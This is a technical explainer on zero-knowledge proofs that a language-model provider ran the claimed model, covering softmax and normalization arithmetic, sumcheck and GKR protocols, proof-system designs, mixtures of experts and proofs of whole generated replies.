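Softmax turns each score *z*ᵢ in a row into the weight e^*z*ᵢ/(e^*z*₁ + e^*z*₂ + …). Each weight depends on every score in the row, so a lookup table would need an entry for every combination of scores. Qu and colleagues calculate that 32 scores of 16 bits each would need 2⁵¹² entries. Sun and colleagues avoid this by using two properties of the exponential.

Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so the prover can choose a number that removes the division. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Their sum is 11.107, and its logarithm is 2.408. Subtracting 2.408 from each score gives −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408, whose exponentials are the softmax weights: 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The logarithm would be hard to prove, so the prover calculates it outside the proof and shows only that the weights add up to 1. The sum of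 the weights falls as the subtracted number grows, so only the correct number gives a sum of 1.

What remains is an exponential of one number at a time. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so the prover can split the input into digits and look up each digit separately:

> e^−1.408 = e^−1 · e^−0.4 · e^−0.00 · e^−0.008 = 0.368 · 0.670 · 1 · 0.992 = 0.245

Four tables of ten rows each can cover every input from 0.000 to −9.999, in place of one table of 10,000 rows. The prover shows that the digits recombine into the input, that each digit and its factor form a row of the right table, and that the factors multiply to give the output.

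The system splits each input into five digits and uses a table of 65,536 rows for each, which is enough for 2⁸⁰ possible inputs. The three lowest digits hardly affect the exponential, so the system treats their factors as 1 and checks only that the digits are in range. A large enough digit at the top makes the exponential practically 0, so a table for the highest digits can return 0 for any nonzero digit. Every table with non-trivial factors adds a rounding error, but using fewer tables makes each one larger.

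Because of these rounding errors, the weights in a row rarely add up to exactly 1, and the verifier has to accept a small deviation. Sun and colleagues put the total error at about 0.01, which they compare to the rounding error of the 16-bit floating-point numbers that many language models use. This tolerance lets the prover subtract a slightly different number from the scores, making all the weights in a row up to about 1% larger or smaller, and the proof will still pass. The integer version therefore has no single correct output at this step. *VeriLoRA* (2025) treats softmax the same way in proofs about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

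Qu and colleagues handle softmax differently. They subtract the largest score in the row and look up each exponential in a single table, which is enough because their inputs have only 16 bits. They prove the division with the same inequalities they use for rescaling, and merge it with the multiplication by the values so that one rounding covers both.

The rows also get longer as the model generates text, since each new token adds a score. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) cuts each row into segments of fixed length and fills the unused places with a large negative number. The exponential of that number is practically 0, so the filler doesn't affect the weights. The prover proves each segment separately and merges the proofs into one.

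### Normalization and activation functions

Normalization subtracts the mean of a token's list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation, which requires a square root. The prover can calculate the root outside the proof, then use a range check to prove that it was rounded correctly. For a whole number *x*, the rounded root *q* is correct if (2*q* − 1)² ≤ 4*x* < (2*q* + 1)². The root of 30 is about 5.48, which rounds to 5, and 81 ≤ 120 < 121. A claim of 6 would fail because 121 is greater than 120. Calculating the mean, the variance and the root separately takes three roundings, which Qu and colleagues merge into one. Sun and colleagues instead use two lookups, one to shrink the input to a manageable size and one to find the inverse of its square root.

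Today's models mostly use smoother activation functions than ReLU, such as GELU and SwiGLU. SwiGLU contains the sigmoid function, and GELU can be closely approximated with it. The sigmoid of *z* equals the first output of a softmax over the scores *z* and 0, so Sun and colleagues can reuse their softmax tables. Qu and colleagues replace GELU with ReLU plus a polynomial correction. This changes the function itself, so their integer version differs from the original model by more than rounding.

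### How much accuracy the integer version loses

Researchers usually measure the loss with *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts existing text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options, so lower is better.

| Measured by | Model | Text | Original | Integer version | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
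| Sun and colleagues | OPT, 125 million weights | C4 | 26.56 | 26.65 | 0.3% |
| | OPT, 13 billion | C4 | 12.06 | 12.07 | 0.1% |
| | Llama 2, 7 billion | C4 | 7.036 | 7.049 | 0.2% |
| | Llama 2, 13 billion | C4 | 6.520 | 6.528 | 0.1% |
| Qu and colleagues | GPT-2 | WikiText-2 | 29.3 | 29.5 | 0.7% |
| | GPT-2 | PTB | 41.3 | 41.7 | 1.0% |
| | GPT-2 | LAMBADA | 48.4 | 48.7 | 0.6% |

These losses are small, and within the OPT family they shrink as the models grow, which is encouraging for proofs about larger models. The higher losses for GPT-2 might come from the coarser integers, the replacement of GELU or the model itself, and the figures aren't enough to tell these causes apart. *NanoZK* reports an increase of less than 0.0001, the smallest change its measurements could detect, from its 16-bit tables for softmax, normalization and activation functions.

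The evidence for other recent systems is thinner. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) claim no significant loss in accuracy for *DeepProve*, a system that proves inference by GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3. A copy of the project's README reports that GPT-2 with 12-bit integers has a cosine similarity of at least 99.6% to the floating-point model. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of numbers, and 99.6% corresponds to about 5 degrees. At this angle, two lists of equal magnitude differ by about 9% of that magnitude, so the match is less close than the percentage suggests. The figure also doesn't show how often the model's preferred token changes. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLLM*, claim better numerical fidelity than earlier systems, but their abstract doesn't quantify the improvement.

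### When the loss matters for a benchmark score

If perplexity rises by 0.1%, the model typically gives the correct next token about 0.1% less probability, for example 0.2997 instead of 0.3. A change this small alters the answer to a multiple-choice question only if the top two options were almost tied.

Suppose 10 answers out of 1,000 change, and each change is as likely to help as to hurt. Most of the changes then cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 3 questions, or 0.3 percentage points. The choice of questions introduces more uncertainty, with a standard error of about 1.4 points for a model that gets 70% of 1,000 questions right. A shift of 0.3 points is small enough to ignore when a developer claims 75% and a competitor has 70%, but not when two models are 0.2 points apart, or when a regulation requires 70% and the integer version scores 70.1%.

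The changes may not cancel out, because a coarse integer version could lose more correct answers than it gains. If all 10 changes were for the worse, the score would fall by a full point. FlashProve's 4-bit weights are much coarser than the integers in the table, so these perplexity figures don't apply to it. Long answers are also more fragile than multiple-choice answers, because one changed token can alter everything the model writes after it. The perplexity figures come from general text and may not predict the loss on mathematics or programming problems.

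A developer can settle the question by running both versions on the benchmark and publishing how many answers changed in each direction, though outsiders would have to trust the floating-point results. The comparison is unnecessary if the developer serves the integer version to its customers. In either case, the developer should fix the scales and tables before it sees the benchmark questions. Each choice of scales gives a slightly different model, and a developer who tried many could publish the one that happened to score best.

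## Proving the layers of a network

In each block of the small GPT-2, the first feed-forward matrix turns a token's 768 numbers into 3,072, which takes about 2.4 million multiplications per token. A direct translation into a circuit gives each multiplication its own constraint, so the prover repeats the whole calculation in a much slower form. The prover can avoid this because checking a matrix product takes far less work than calculating it.

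### Checking a product without repeating it

Take a small layer with its inputs in *A*, its weights in *B* and its outputs in *C*:

> *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], *C* = *AB* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a quick check for such products in 1977. The checker picks a random list of numbers, say (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it. *C* times (1, 2) is (63, 143). *B* times (1, 2) is (17, 23), and *A* times (17, 23) is also (63, 143). The checker has confirmed the product without multiplying *A* by *B*. If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, *C* times (1, 2) would have been (63, 145).

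Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices by the ordinary method takes 69 billion multiplications, while Freivalds' check takes 50 million. But the checker has to read both matrices and their product, and a customer of a closed model can't see the weights. In the sumcheck protocol, the prover reads the matrices and the verifier checks only a few numbers.

### The sumcheck protocol

The protocol treats a matrix as a function of its row and column numbers, then extends that function to points that are not in the matrix. If *x* is the row of *C* and *z* the column, both counted from 0, the extension is

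> *C*(*x*, *z*) = 19(1 − *x*)(1 − *z*) + 22(1 − *x*)*z* + 43*x*(1 − *z*) + 50*xz*

At *x* = 1 and *z* = 0, for example, every term but the third is zero and the result is 43, as in the matrix. Cryptographers call this polynomial the *multilinear extension* because no variable has a power above one. A larger matrix needs one variable for each binary digit of the row and column numbers, so 1,024 rows need ten variables.

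Each entry of *C* is a sum of products of entries of *A* and *B*, and the extensions obey the same rule:

> *C*(*x*, *z*) = *A*(*x*, 0) · *B*(0, *z*) + *A*(*x*, 1) · *B*(1, *z*)

The check then goes as follows:

1. The verifier picks a random point, (2, 3). The extension of the claimed *C* there is 38 − 66 − 172 + 300 = 100.
2. The prover sets the row of *A* to 2, which gives *A*(2, *y*) = 5 + *y*, and the column of *B* to 3, which gives *B*(*y*, 3) = 8 + 2*y*. It sends their product, *g*(*y*) = (5 + *y*)(8 + 2*y*).
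3. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. The verifier sends a random challenge, *y* = 4, and calculates *g*(4) = 144 from the polynomial it received.
5. It obtains *A*(2, 4) = 9 and *B*(4, 3) = 16 and checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

Suppose the prover changes the 50 in *C* to 51. The extension at (2, 3) rises by 2 · 3 = 6, so the claim becomes 106, and the honest polynomial fails step 3 because its values at 0 and 1 still add up to 100. The prover could instead send a false polynomial such as 40 + 26*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 66. It passes step 3, but at the challenge *y* = 3 it gives 118, while the true factors give 8 × 14 = 112. This polynomial was chosen to match the true one at *y* = 4, where both equal 144, so it would have worked if the prover had known in advance that the challenge would be 4. The two polynomials also agree at *y* = 0, but nowhere else,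 because two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two points.

The chance that a cheating prover goes undetected in a round is therefore at most the degree of the polynomial divided by the size of the field. For a matrix product, the degree is 2.

The example needs only one round because *A* has two columns. In general, the prover wants to show that a polynomial *f* in *k* variables adds up to *H* over all combinations of zeros and ones:

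1. The prover sends a polynomial in one variable, *g*₁(*Y*), which is the sum of *f* over all the other variables.
2. The verifier checks that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = *H* and sends a random number *r*₁.
3. The remaining claim is that *f*, with its first variable fixed at *r*₁, adds up to *g*₁(*r*₁). The two parties repeat the steps for the next variable.
4. After *k* rounds, no sum is left. The verifier needs only the value of *f* at the point (*r*₁, …, *r*ₖ).

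For instance, the inner product of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8) is 5 + 12 + 21 + 32 = 70. With two binary digits for the position, the extensions of the two lists are 1 + 2*y*₁ + *y*₂ and 5 + 2*y*₁ + *y*₂. In the first round, the prover sends 17 + 28*Y* + 8*Y*², and the verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 to check that 17 + 53 = 70. At the challenge 2, this polynomial equals 105, which becomes the new claim. In the second round, the prover sends (5 + *Y*)(9 + *Y*), and the verifier checks that 45 + 60 = 105. At the challenge 3, this polynomial equals 96, which matches the product of the two extensions at (2, 3), 8 · 12.

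The chance of error adds up over the rounds. A sum of 1,024 terms takes ten rounds of degree 2, so the total chance of missing a false sum is at most 20 divided by the size of the field. In a 254-bit field that is about 2⁻²⁵⁰. In a 31-bit field it would be about one in 100 million, which is far too high when a prover can retry in private. *Sable* calculates with 31-bit numbers because they fit in one machine word, but draws its sumcheck challenges from an extension field with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

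There is also a small risk that a wrong matrix goes undetected because its extension happens to match the right one's at the starting point (2, 3). Changing 50 to 51 adds *xz* to the extension, so the error would have gone unnoticed if *x* or *z* had been 0. In general, the risk is at most the number of row and column variables divided by the field size.

The prover's tables halve in size each round, which limits its work. Fixing the first variable at 2 turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (5, 6), and fixing the next at 3 turns (5, 6) into 8. The prover does most of its work before the sumcheck, when it combines the rows of *A* and the columns of *B* at the random point. For *a* tokens and a weight matrix with *n* rows and *b* columns, this takes about *an* + *nb* multiplications, compared with *anb* for the product. With 32 tokens and GPT-2's 768 × 3,072 matrix, that is 2.4 million multiplications compared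 with 75 million. With 1,024 tokens, it is 3.1 million compared with 2.4 billion. With a single token, the two are almost equal, because the prover still has to read every weight. Proving many tokens together is therefore much more efficient than proving them one at a time.

### From the output back to the input

The sumcheck on *C* ended with the values *A*(2, 4) = 9 and *B*(4, 3) = 16. The verifier can't calculate either value because both matrices are secret, and the two values must be checked in different ways.

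*B* contains weights, so the prover opens the published weight commitment at the point (4, 3) and shows that the committed polynomial has the value 16 there. This step links the proof to the commitment.

*A* contains the outputs of the layer before. The value of its extension at (2, 4) becomes the claim the prover must justify next. Suppose the earlier layer multiplied the input [[1, 0], [1, 1]] by the weights [[1, 2], [2, 2]], which gives *A*. The prover sends *h*(*y*) = (1 + *y*)(5 − 3*y*), and *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 5 + 4 = 9, which matches the claimed value. At the challenge 2, *h* is −3. The verifier calculates the extension of the public input at (2, 2), which is 3, and the prover opens the commitment to the earlier weights at (2, 4), which gives −1. Their product is −3, which matches *h*(2) and completes the chain.

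This way of passing claims from the output back to the input is the *GKR protocol*, after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. Their original version covers any circuit whose additions and multiplications come in layers. If *V*ᵢ holds the values of layer *i* and layer *i* + 1 lies one step closer to the input, then

> *V*ᵢ(*z*) = Σ over *x*, *y* of add(*z*, *x*, *y*) · (*V*ᵢ₊₁(*x*) + *V*ᵢ₊₁(*y*)) + mult(*z*, *x*, *y*) · *V*ᵢ₊₁(*x*) · *V*ᵢ₊₁(*y*)

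Here add(*z*, *x*, *y*) is 1 if gate *z* adds the values *x* and *y*, and 0 otherwise; mult works the same way for multiplication. A sumcheck over *x* and *y* turns a claim about one layer into claims about the next. The general formula is wasteful for a neural network, because matrix products are wired so regularly that the direct sumcheck above can replace it. *Sable* credits Thaler's 2013 work with provers for matrix products that do work linear in the size of the computation. It credits the later system Libra with achieving the same for arbitrary circuits and adding zero knowledge.

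The other steps of a transformer block also fit into the chain. The extension of a sum of two matrices is the sum of their extensions, so a claim about a residual connection splits into a claim about each of its inputs. The same activations then feed two parts of the network, so there are two claims about them, say *A*(2, 4) = 9 and *A*(3, 1) = 8. The verifier picks a random number, such as 10, and the prover uses a single sumcheck to show that 9 + 10 · 8 = 89 is the matching combination of *A*'s entries. This leaves one claim about *A* at a new point.

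For rounding, the equation from the last section sets the product equal to 256 times the quotient plus a remainder. Because this equation is linear, it also holds between the extensions at any point. The prover supplies the value of the remainder's extension at that point, which turns a claim about the quotient into a claim about the product. The prover also uses a lookup argument to show that all the remainders are in range. Proving an entry-by-entry product of two lists, as in SwiGLU, takes a sumcheck of degree 3.

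The prover can only calculate the network forwards but has to prove it backwards, so it must either store every layer's values or recalculate them. For a sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model with 32 billion parameters, *Sable* has to commit to about 6 × 10¹¹ values, or 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. It goes through the model twice, recalculates values instead of storing them, and never holds more than one layer's witness at a time.

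Each proof's chain also ends in new openings of the weights, and each opening leaks an equation in the weights unless the prover masks it. *Sable* does not mask the openings and estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. A busy provider could produce that many in minutes. Because of this leak, the developer of *Sable* recommends the current version for open models.

### Four ways to build the system

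Most published systems take one of four approaches. General-purpose systems such as ZKML and the open-source toolkit EZKL translate the network into a circuit for Halo2, an existing proof system. Sumcheck designs such as zkCNN, zkLLM, zkGPT and DeepProve use the protocols just described. Layer-by-layer designs such as NanoZK make many smaller proofs and join them. The fourth approach, used by FlashProve, combines hash-based commitments with a prover for mixtures of experts.

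| | Prover time depends mainly on | Memory must hold | Proof size depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| General circuits | number of cells in the circuit | the whole circuit | number of columns in the circuit |
| Sumcheck designs | weights and activations, plus lookups | the values of all layers, unless the prover recalculates them | number of layers and the openings of the commitments |
| Proofs by layer | the sum of the pieces, plus the work of joining them | the largest piece | number of pieces, or constant after merging |
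| Hash-based, for mixtures of experts | encoding and hashing the active computation | all the weights, with one segment at a time on the graphics card | number of opened positions and their Merkle hashes |

The approaches overlap. *Sable*, for instance, uses both sumcheck and hash-based commitments. Few studies compare the approaches under the same conditions. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked several proof systems on the same set of multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of matrix products and activation functions. For language models, researchers usually compare their own timings with figures from other papers, which used different machines and models.

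### General-purpose circuits

Halo2 represents a computation as a grid of numbers. Fixed rules relate the cells in each row. For example, a rule can require the third cell to be the product of the first two. The compiler decides where each value goes and adds rules to copy values between distant cells. The prover treats each column as a polynomial and commits to it.

Any operation that can be written as a circuit will work, so a developer can support a new kind of layer without designing a protocol for it. This generality adds work for the prover, which has to commit to every cell, including intermediate products that a sumcheck doesn't need. With an elliptic-curve commitment, each cell takes a slow curve operation. Converting the columns into polynomials adds a logarithmic factor, so the time grows like *N* log *N* for *N* rows. *N* also has to be a power of two, so a model that needs slightly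 more rows than one power of two requires a grid twice as large.

Memory often runs out first, because the prover works on the whole grid at once. *NanoZK* tested EZKL on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. EZKL proved an attention part of width 16 and a feed-forward part of width 64, but larger circuits ran out of memory during compilation. The exact limit is unclear, since a chart in the same paper shows EZKL proofs up to width 512. Either limit is below GPT-2's width of 768.

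Adding rows barely lengthens a Halo2 proof, but each extra column adds commitments and values to it. Proofs can therefore be very small, like the 15-kilobyte proof for the reduced GPT-2 in the Artemis tests. But *NanoZK*'s chart shows EZKL's proof growing to more than 14 megabytes at width 512.

### Sumcheck designs

zkCNN applied sumcheck to convolutions, the operation in which an image classifier slides a small grid of weights across a picture. zkLLM applied it to the matrix products of a language model. Both avoid committing to most of the intermediate results of the linear steps, because the next claim in the chain accounts for them.

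Since the linear steps are so efficient, lookups take up much of the remaining time, as they did in zkGPT. The layers also have to be proved in sequence, because each proof depends on a claim from the layer after it, so many of a processor's cores may sit idle during a narrow layer. Qu and colleagues rearrange their circuits with a technique they call "circuit squeeze" so that more of the work can run in parallel. *Sable* keeps the hashing for the Fiat–Shamir transform on the graphics card, so the prover doesn't have to return to the main processor after every round.

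The choice of field also affects proving time. zkLLM and zkGPT use large prime fields in which one number can hold any intermediate value. A 31-bit field is much faster, but a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can already reach 2²⁹, close to the limit. *Sable* therefore proves bounds at each step to ensure that values don't wrap around the field's prime, *p*. It also splits its lookups into batches smaller than *p*, because a false entry that appeared exactly *p* times would count as zero modulo *p*.

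A prover that doesn't use *Sable*'s two passes needs enough memory for the values of all layers. Gailly and colleagues distribute the proof across several machines, which reduces the memory each one needs and speeds up proving.

The sumcheck messages are short. A product with 1,024 terms takes ten rounds of three numbers, or 960 bytes in a 254-bit field, so the proof grows with the number of layers but only slightly with their width. The choice of commitment affects proof size more. An elliptic-curve commitment adds a short opening, whereas with *Sable*'s hash-based commitment the proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes, after changes that reduced it from 360.

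In a plain GKR proof, the verifier also has to follow the layers one by one, so it learns their number and sizes. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) observes that no earlier approach hid the architecture with strictly linear prover time and logarithmic proof size. Developers of closed models who consider the architecture a trade secret would have to give up some of that speed.

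### Separate proofs for each layer

A prover that runs out of memory can divide the network into pieces and prove each one separately. The verifier must then be sure that the outputs of each piece are the inputs to the next. Otherwise, a cheating provider could prove layer 5 correctly on inputs that layer 4 never produced.

*NanoZK* makes one Halo2 proof for the attention part of each block and another for the feed-forward part. At each boundary between these parts, the prover publishes a commitment to the activations. The proof before the boundary shows that its outputs match this commitment, and the next proof shows that its inputs match it too. A chain of SHA-256 hashes ties the boundary commitments together in order. The prover calculates these hashes outside the circuits, where they take far less computation.

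The error probabilities of the pieces add up. For a model with 32 layers, *NanoZK* counts 34 steps, including the embedding and the output, and allows for a false proof or a broken commitment at each. This gives 102 possible failures, each with a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁸, and their sum is the 3 × 10⁻³⁷ given in the first section. Splitting a proof into pieces therefore weakens security very little, provided that the verifier checks every piece.

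An auditor with little time may want to check only some layers. *NanoZK* ranks the layers by how much small errors in them affect the model's predictions. Checking the top half of the ranking covered about 10 percentage points more of this sensitivity than checking a random half. A provider who can guess the ranking can cheat in the layers that the auditor will skip, so this does not replace the full check.

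Peak memory now depends on the largest piece, and many machines can prove the pieces at the same time. Each piece's proof takes less than 4 kilobytes, and the proofs for 12 layers total about 83 kilobytes. The evidence for larger models is limited. On a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, *NanoZK* measured complete blocks only up to a width of 128 and ran out of memory at 256, so its timings for blocks the size of GPT-2's are projections. The paper also reports that the proving time for the feed-forward part stays constant from width 64 to 768 because the circuit always has 131,072 rows, some of which smaller models leave unused. The two feed-forward matrices in a GPT-2 block hold 4.7 million weights, so each row would have to handle 36 of them at once. An independent test should confirm this result before anyone relies on it.

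With recursion, the prover can merge the pieces into one short proof. It builds a circuit that performs the verifier's checks on two proofs, then proves that this circuit accepted both. Repeating this in a tree turns any number of proofs into one. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* uses this method for ZK-DeepSeek, a version of DeepSeek-V3, which is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. The system cuts large matrices into small segments, proves each segment and merges the proofs, first within a layer and then across layers. The final proof has the same size however deep the model is. Each merge adds proving work, because the prover has to express the verifier's calculations as a circuit. A proof over one elliptic curve is easiest to check in the field of another, so the system alternates between a pair of curves.

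Each matrix product in ZK-DeepSeek relies on a random check that needs only one challenge, *z*, and no rounds. The prover gives each entry of *C* its own power of *z*. With *z* = 2, the entries of the earlier example combine to

> 19 + 2 · 22 + 4 · 43 + 8 · 50 = 635

The prover also combines the columns of *A* with the powers 1 and 4, which gives 13 and 18, and the rows of *B* with the powers 1 and 2, which gives 17 and 23. Then 13 · 17 + 18 · 23 = 221 + 414 = 635. This computation takes on the order of *an* + *nb* constraints, the same order as the prover's work in the sumcheck. The verifier links two layers by comparing the combined value of one layer's outputs with that of the next layer's inputs.

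According to the paper, the prover can also reuse its proof about a weight matrix in later multiplications, which would save a lot of work. But the combined rows of *B* depend on *z*, so reusing them appears to require reusing *z*, and a prover who knows *z* in advance can cheat. If *z* = 2, for example, the prover could raise the 19 to 21 and lower the 22 to 21 without changing the total of 635. A safe version would need a fresh *z* for each proof or some other safeguard.

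Folding combines proofs with less computation. The prover merges two claims into a single claim of the same form, instead of proving that each of two proofs is valid. For example, the two-weight model from the first section gives 26 on (2, 4) and 3 on (1, 0). With a random factor of 2, the merged claim is that the model gives 26 + 2 · 3 = 32 on (2, 4) + 2 · (1, 0) = (4, 4), which is true because 3 · 4 + 5 · 4 = 32. After many such steps, the prover has only one claim left to prove. When a step multiplies two secret values, merging produces an extra term, which the prover must commit to and include in the merged claim. ZKTorch (2025), from the group behind ZKML, folds the claims of many basic operations. Yang and colleagues also divide inference into reusable operators, each with its own proof, so that developers can assemble a proof for a new architecture from them.

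### Why a mixture of experts is cheaper to prove

In a mixture of experts, a block contains many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts. A small matrix called the router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring experts process it. Llama 4 Maverick uses only 4% of its parameters for each token, so a dense model of the same size would take 25 times as many multiplications. It would also produce many more intermediate values, and the prover has to round each one and prove that the rounding is correct.

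The prover can leave out the unused experts only if it proves that the router rejected them. Otherwise a provider could send every token to the same expert and load only that one. The router's scores come from an ordinary matrix product. If they are 12, 31, 7 and 25 and the model uses one expert per token, the prover shows that the differences 31 − 12, 31 − 7 and 31 − 25 are not negative, which takes three range checks. This adds little work compared with proving the experts.

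FlashProve uses the saving in a hash-based system, which according to *Sable* works in a 64-bit field. The prover has to encode and hash the values of the computation, so proving time depends heavily on the number of values.

For a single token, the prover touches only the roughly 17 billion active parameters, as Help Net Security writes, but different tokens use different experts. In a layer with 128 experts that assigns one to each token, a request of 1,024 tokens sends an average of eight tokens to each expert. If the router spreads them evenly, almost every expert is used, and the prover has to read almost all of the layer's weights. Using one expert per token then saves only the work that grows with the number of tokens. Proving several requests together spreads the reading over more tokens, and FlashProve's fastest published rate comes from batches of 24 requests.

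*Sable* comes closest to directly testing how proving time depends on the number of active parameters, because it used the same prover on two models of similar total size. Qwen3-32B is dense, while Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. For 4,096 tokens, the proof took 121.8 seconds for the dense model and 84.7 seconds for the mixture, which is only 30% less time with about a tenth of the active parameters. The models also differ in depth and width, so the comparison isn't clean, but developers can't assume that proving time falls in proportion to the active share. FlashProve benefits more from the smaller active share. *Sable* reports that FlashProve needs 6 to 11 times less time per active parameter and token than *Sable*'s own proof of Qwen3-30B-A3B, though at a shorter context, where attention takes less work.

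Song's design can skip more because it proves only a sample of the computation. Song commits to the weights in tiles, and the prover's work grows with the number of tiles that the sampled blocks use. The prover never reads an expert that no sampled block uses.

A mixture of experts doesn't reduce the memory needed for the weights, since the next token may need any of the experts. FlashProve runs on one graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory and streams the weights through it in layer-sized segments. The rest stays in main memory. FlashProve needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory according to Help Net Security and about 260 according to *Sable*.

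Infobae reports that FlashProve accepts only mixtures of experts. The cryptography doesn't require this restriction, since *Sable* uses similar codes and Merkle trees for dense models. Infobae also relays a warning from Anthropic that proving time could reveal information about the weights. Routing is one plausible source of such a leak, because the weights determine which experts a prompt activates, and a prover that does less work for some combinations of experts would finish sooner on some prompts than on others. Making every proof take the same amount of time would prevent this leak but lose some of the time saved.

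## Proving a generated reply

A language model writes a reply one token at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again on the result. Proving this loop step by step would take a lot of computation. Gailly and colleagues note that the circuit would either grow with the square of the text's length or have to simulate a computer's memory. The prover can skip the loop because it already has the finished reply.

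### One pass over the finished reply

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the reply is "Paris", a full stop and a stop token, which ends the text. If each word is one token, the prover runs the network once over seven tokens: the five in the prompt, "Paris" and the full stop. One run is enough because the network is *causal*, meaning that the scores at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. The scores after "is" are therefore the same whether or not "Paris" follows. The prover shows that "Paris" was the right choice given those scores, and does the same for the full stop and the stop token. The stop token is never fed into the network, so a prompt of *P* tokens and a reply of *G* tokens take *P* + *G* − 1 positions.

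Knowing the reply in advance doesn't help a prover cheat. If the rule for choosing tokens is deterministic, only one token can pass each check, given the tokens before it, so the only reply that passes every check is the one the generation loop would have produced.

The single pass is also faster to prove than the loop, but it has to give exactly the same scores. The two can round differently in floating-point arithmetic, so *Sable* uses an integer model in which every rounding step has one correct result.

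### What the prover checks at each position

The simplest rule, *greedy decoding*, always takes the token with the highest score. The prover shows that no other score is higher, using range checks like those for the router in a mixture of experts. Qwen2.5-32B's vocabulary has 152,064 entries, so a reply of 1,000 tokens needs about 152 million comparisons. The rule must also settle ties, and *Sable* chooses the tied token that comes first in the vocabulary.

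Most chatbots instead pick tokens at random, favouring those with higher scores. To make this provable, *Sable* derives the random numbers from a seed. For example, suppose three tokens have scores 0, 1 and 2 below the highest. The table for e⁻ˣ in the section on arithmetic gives them the weights 8, 3 and 1, which add up to 12. The first token gets the numbers 0 to 7, the second gets 8 to 10 and the third gets 11. If the seed produces the fraction 0.7, then 0.7 · 12 = 8.4, which rounds down to 8, so the model must choose the second token. The prover shows that 8 lies between 8 and 10. *Sable*'s real weights are finer, but any token less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the top one still gets a weight of 0 and can never be chosen.

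A provider that could choose the seed could try many seeds and send whichever reply it preferred, with a valid proof. *Sable* prevents this by deriving the seed from a hash of the weight commitment, the prompt, the decoding settings and a random number from the customer. The provider could still refuse to answer until a customer's number gave a reply it preferred, so customers would need to track refusals.

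Song combines the provider's committed sampling key with one random number from the customer and one from the provider. The provider's number prevents a customer from repeating the same random choices to probe the model's scores. However, the provider can generate several replies with different numbers and choose which one to send. Song excludes this from the guarantee because it saves no computing time, but a provider could use it to slant answers.

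Choosing a token at random from the whole vocabulary is also laborious to prove. Services often use *top-p sampling*, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, such as 95%, and normally requires sorting the vocabulary. Song estimated that proving an ordinary version of this rule takes about 218 committed values per vocabulary entry, or 33 million per generated token for Qwen3-0.6B. Song's replacement avoids sorting by first picking a group of 32 tokens and then a token within that group. It gives the same probabilities up to rounding and should need 13 to 24 values per entry. A provider would have to use the replacement in its live service, and in Song's tests it slowed generation by 4% to 7%.

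The prover must also show that the reply ended where it should. *Sable* requires the reply to end with a stop token or at the maximum length, and to contain no earlier stop token. Without this rule, a valid reply would still be valid if cut off at any point, so a provider could shorten replies to save computing time. According to *Sable*, FlashProve has no such rule, so a shortened reply passes as a complete one.

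### One token or the whole reply

Gailly and colleagues call DeepProve the first system to prove full inference efficiently for all the tokens generated from a prompt. They describe zkGPT, by Qu and colleagues, as a partial proof of concept for a single token, and zkLLM as limited to components such as softmax. *Sable*, however, describes zkLLM as a system that proves language models. DeepProve's claim to be first is more plausible if it is limited to whole replies, since a proof of one forward pass does not prove a whole reply. *Sable*, published five months after DeepProve, also proves whole replies.

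FlashProve's main benchmark proved one generated token per request. By default, the proof shows that a token is the greedy continuation of a text, but not where that text came from, even if the text already contains half the reply. As Ticong notes, checking part of a reply does not authenticate the rest. Proving a 500-token reply this way would take 500 proofs of about 19 megabytes each, or about 9.5 gigabytes in total.

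An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply in one proof. Anthropic's team measured no difference in speed, presumably because the prover has to process every position anyway. But the setting doesn't require each token to be the top-ranked one, because FlashProve's integer model differs from ordinary inference.

### When the served version and the integer version disagree

Floating-point results depend on the order of additions, the software, and the number of other requests in the batch, and an integer version rounds differently from the floating-point one. When two tokens are nearly tied, these differences can reverse their order, and an honestly generated reply then fails an exact proof.

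In Anthropic's test of FlashProve, none of the 192 stored floating-point replies matched the integer model's top token at every position, even though the integer model read the preceding stored text each time. The team scored the replies without running the full cryptographic verification, but verification could not make a failing reply pass.

This result is less surprising given how often individual tokens differ. *Sable* reports that FlashProve's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, only about one in 1,100 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout. Real replies may match somewhat more often, because a model usually predicts its own text better than text from other sources. Random sampling would make matches rarer, since a sampled token often isn't the top one.

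Part of the gap probably comes from the 4-bit weights rather than the proof system. Ordinary 8-bit formats also change some top tokens. In *Sable*'s tests on three models, they gave the same top token as the 16-bit version at 92% to 96% of positions.

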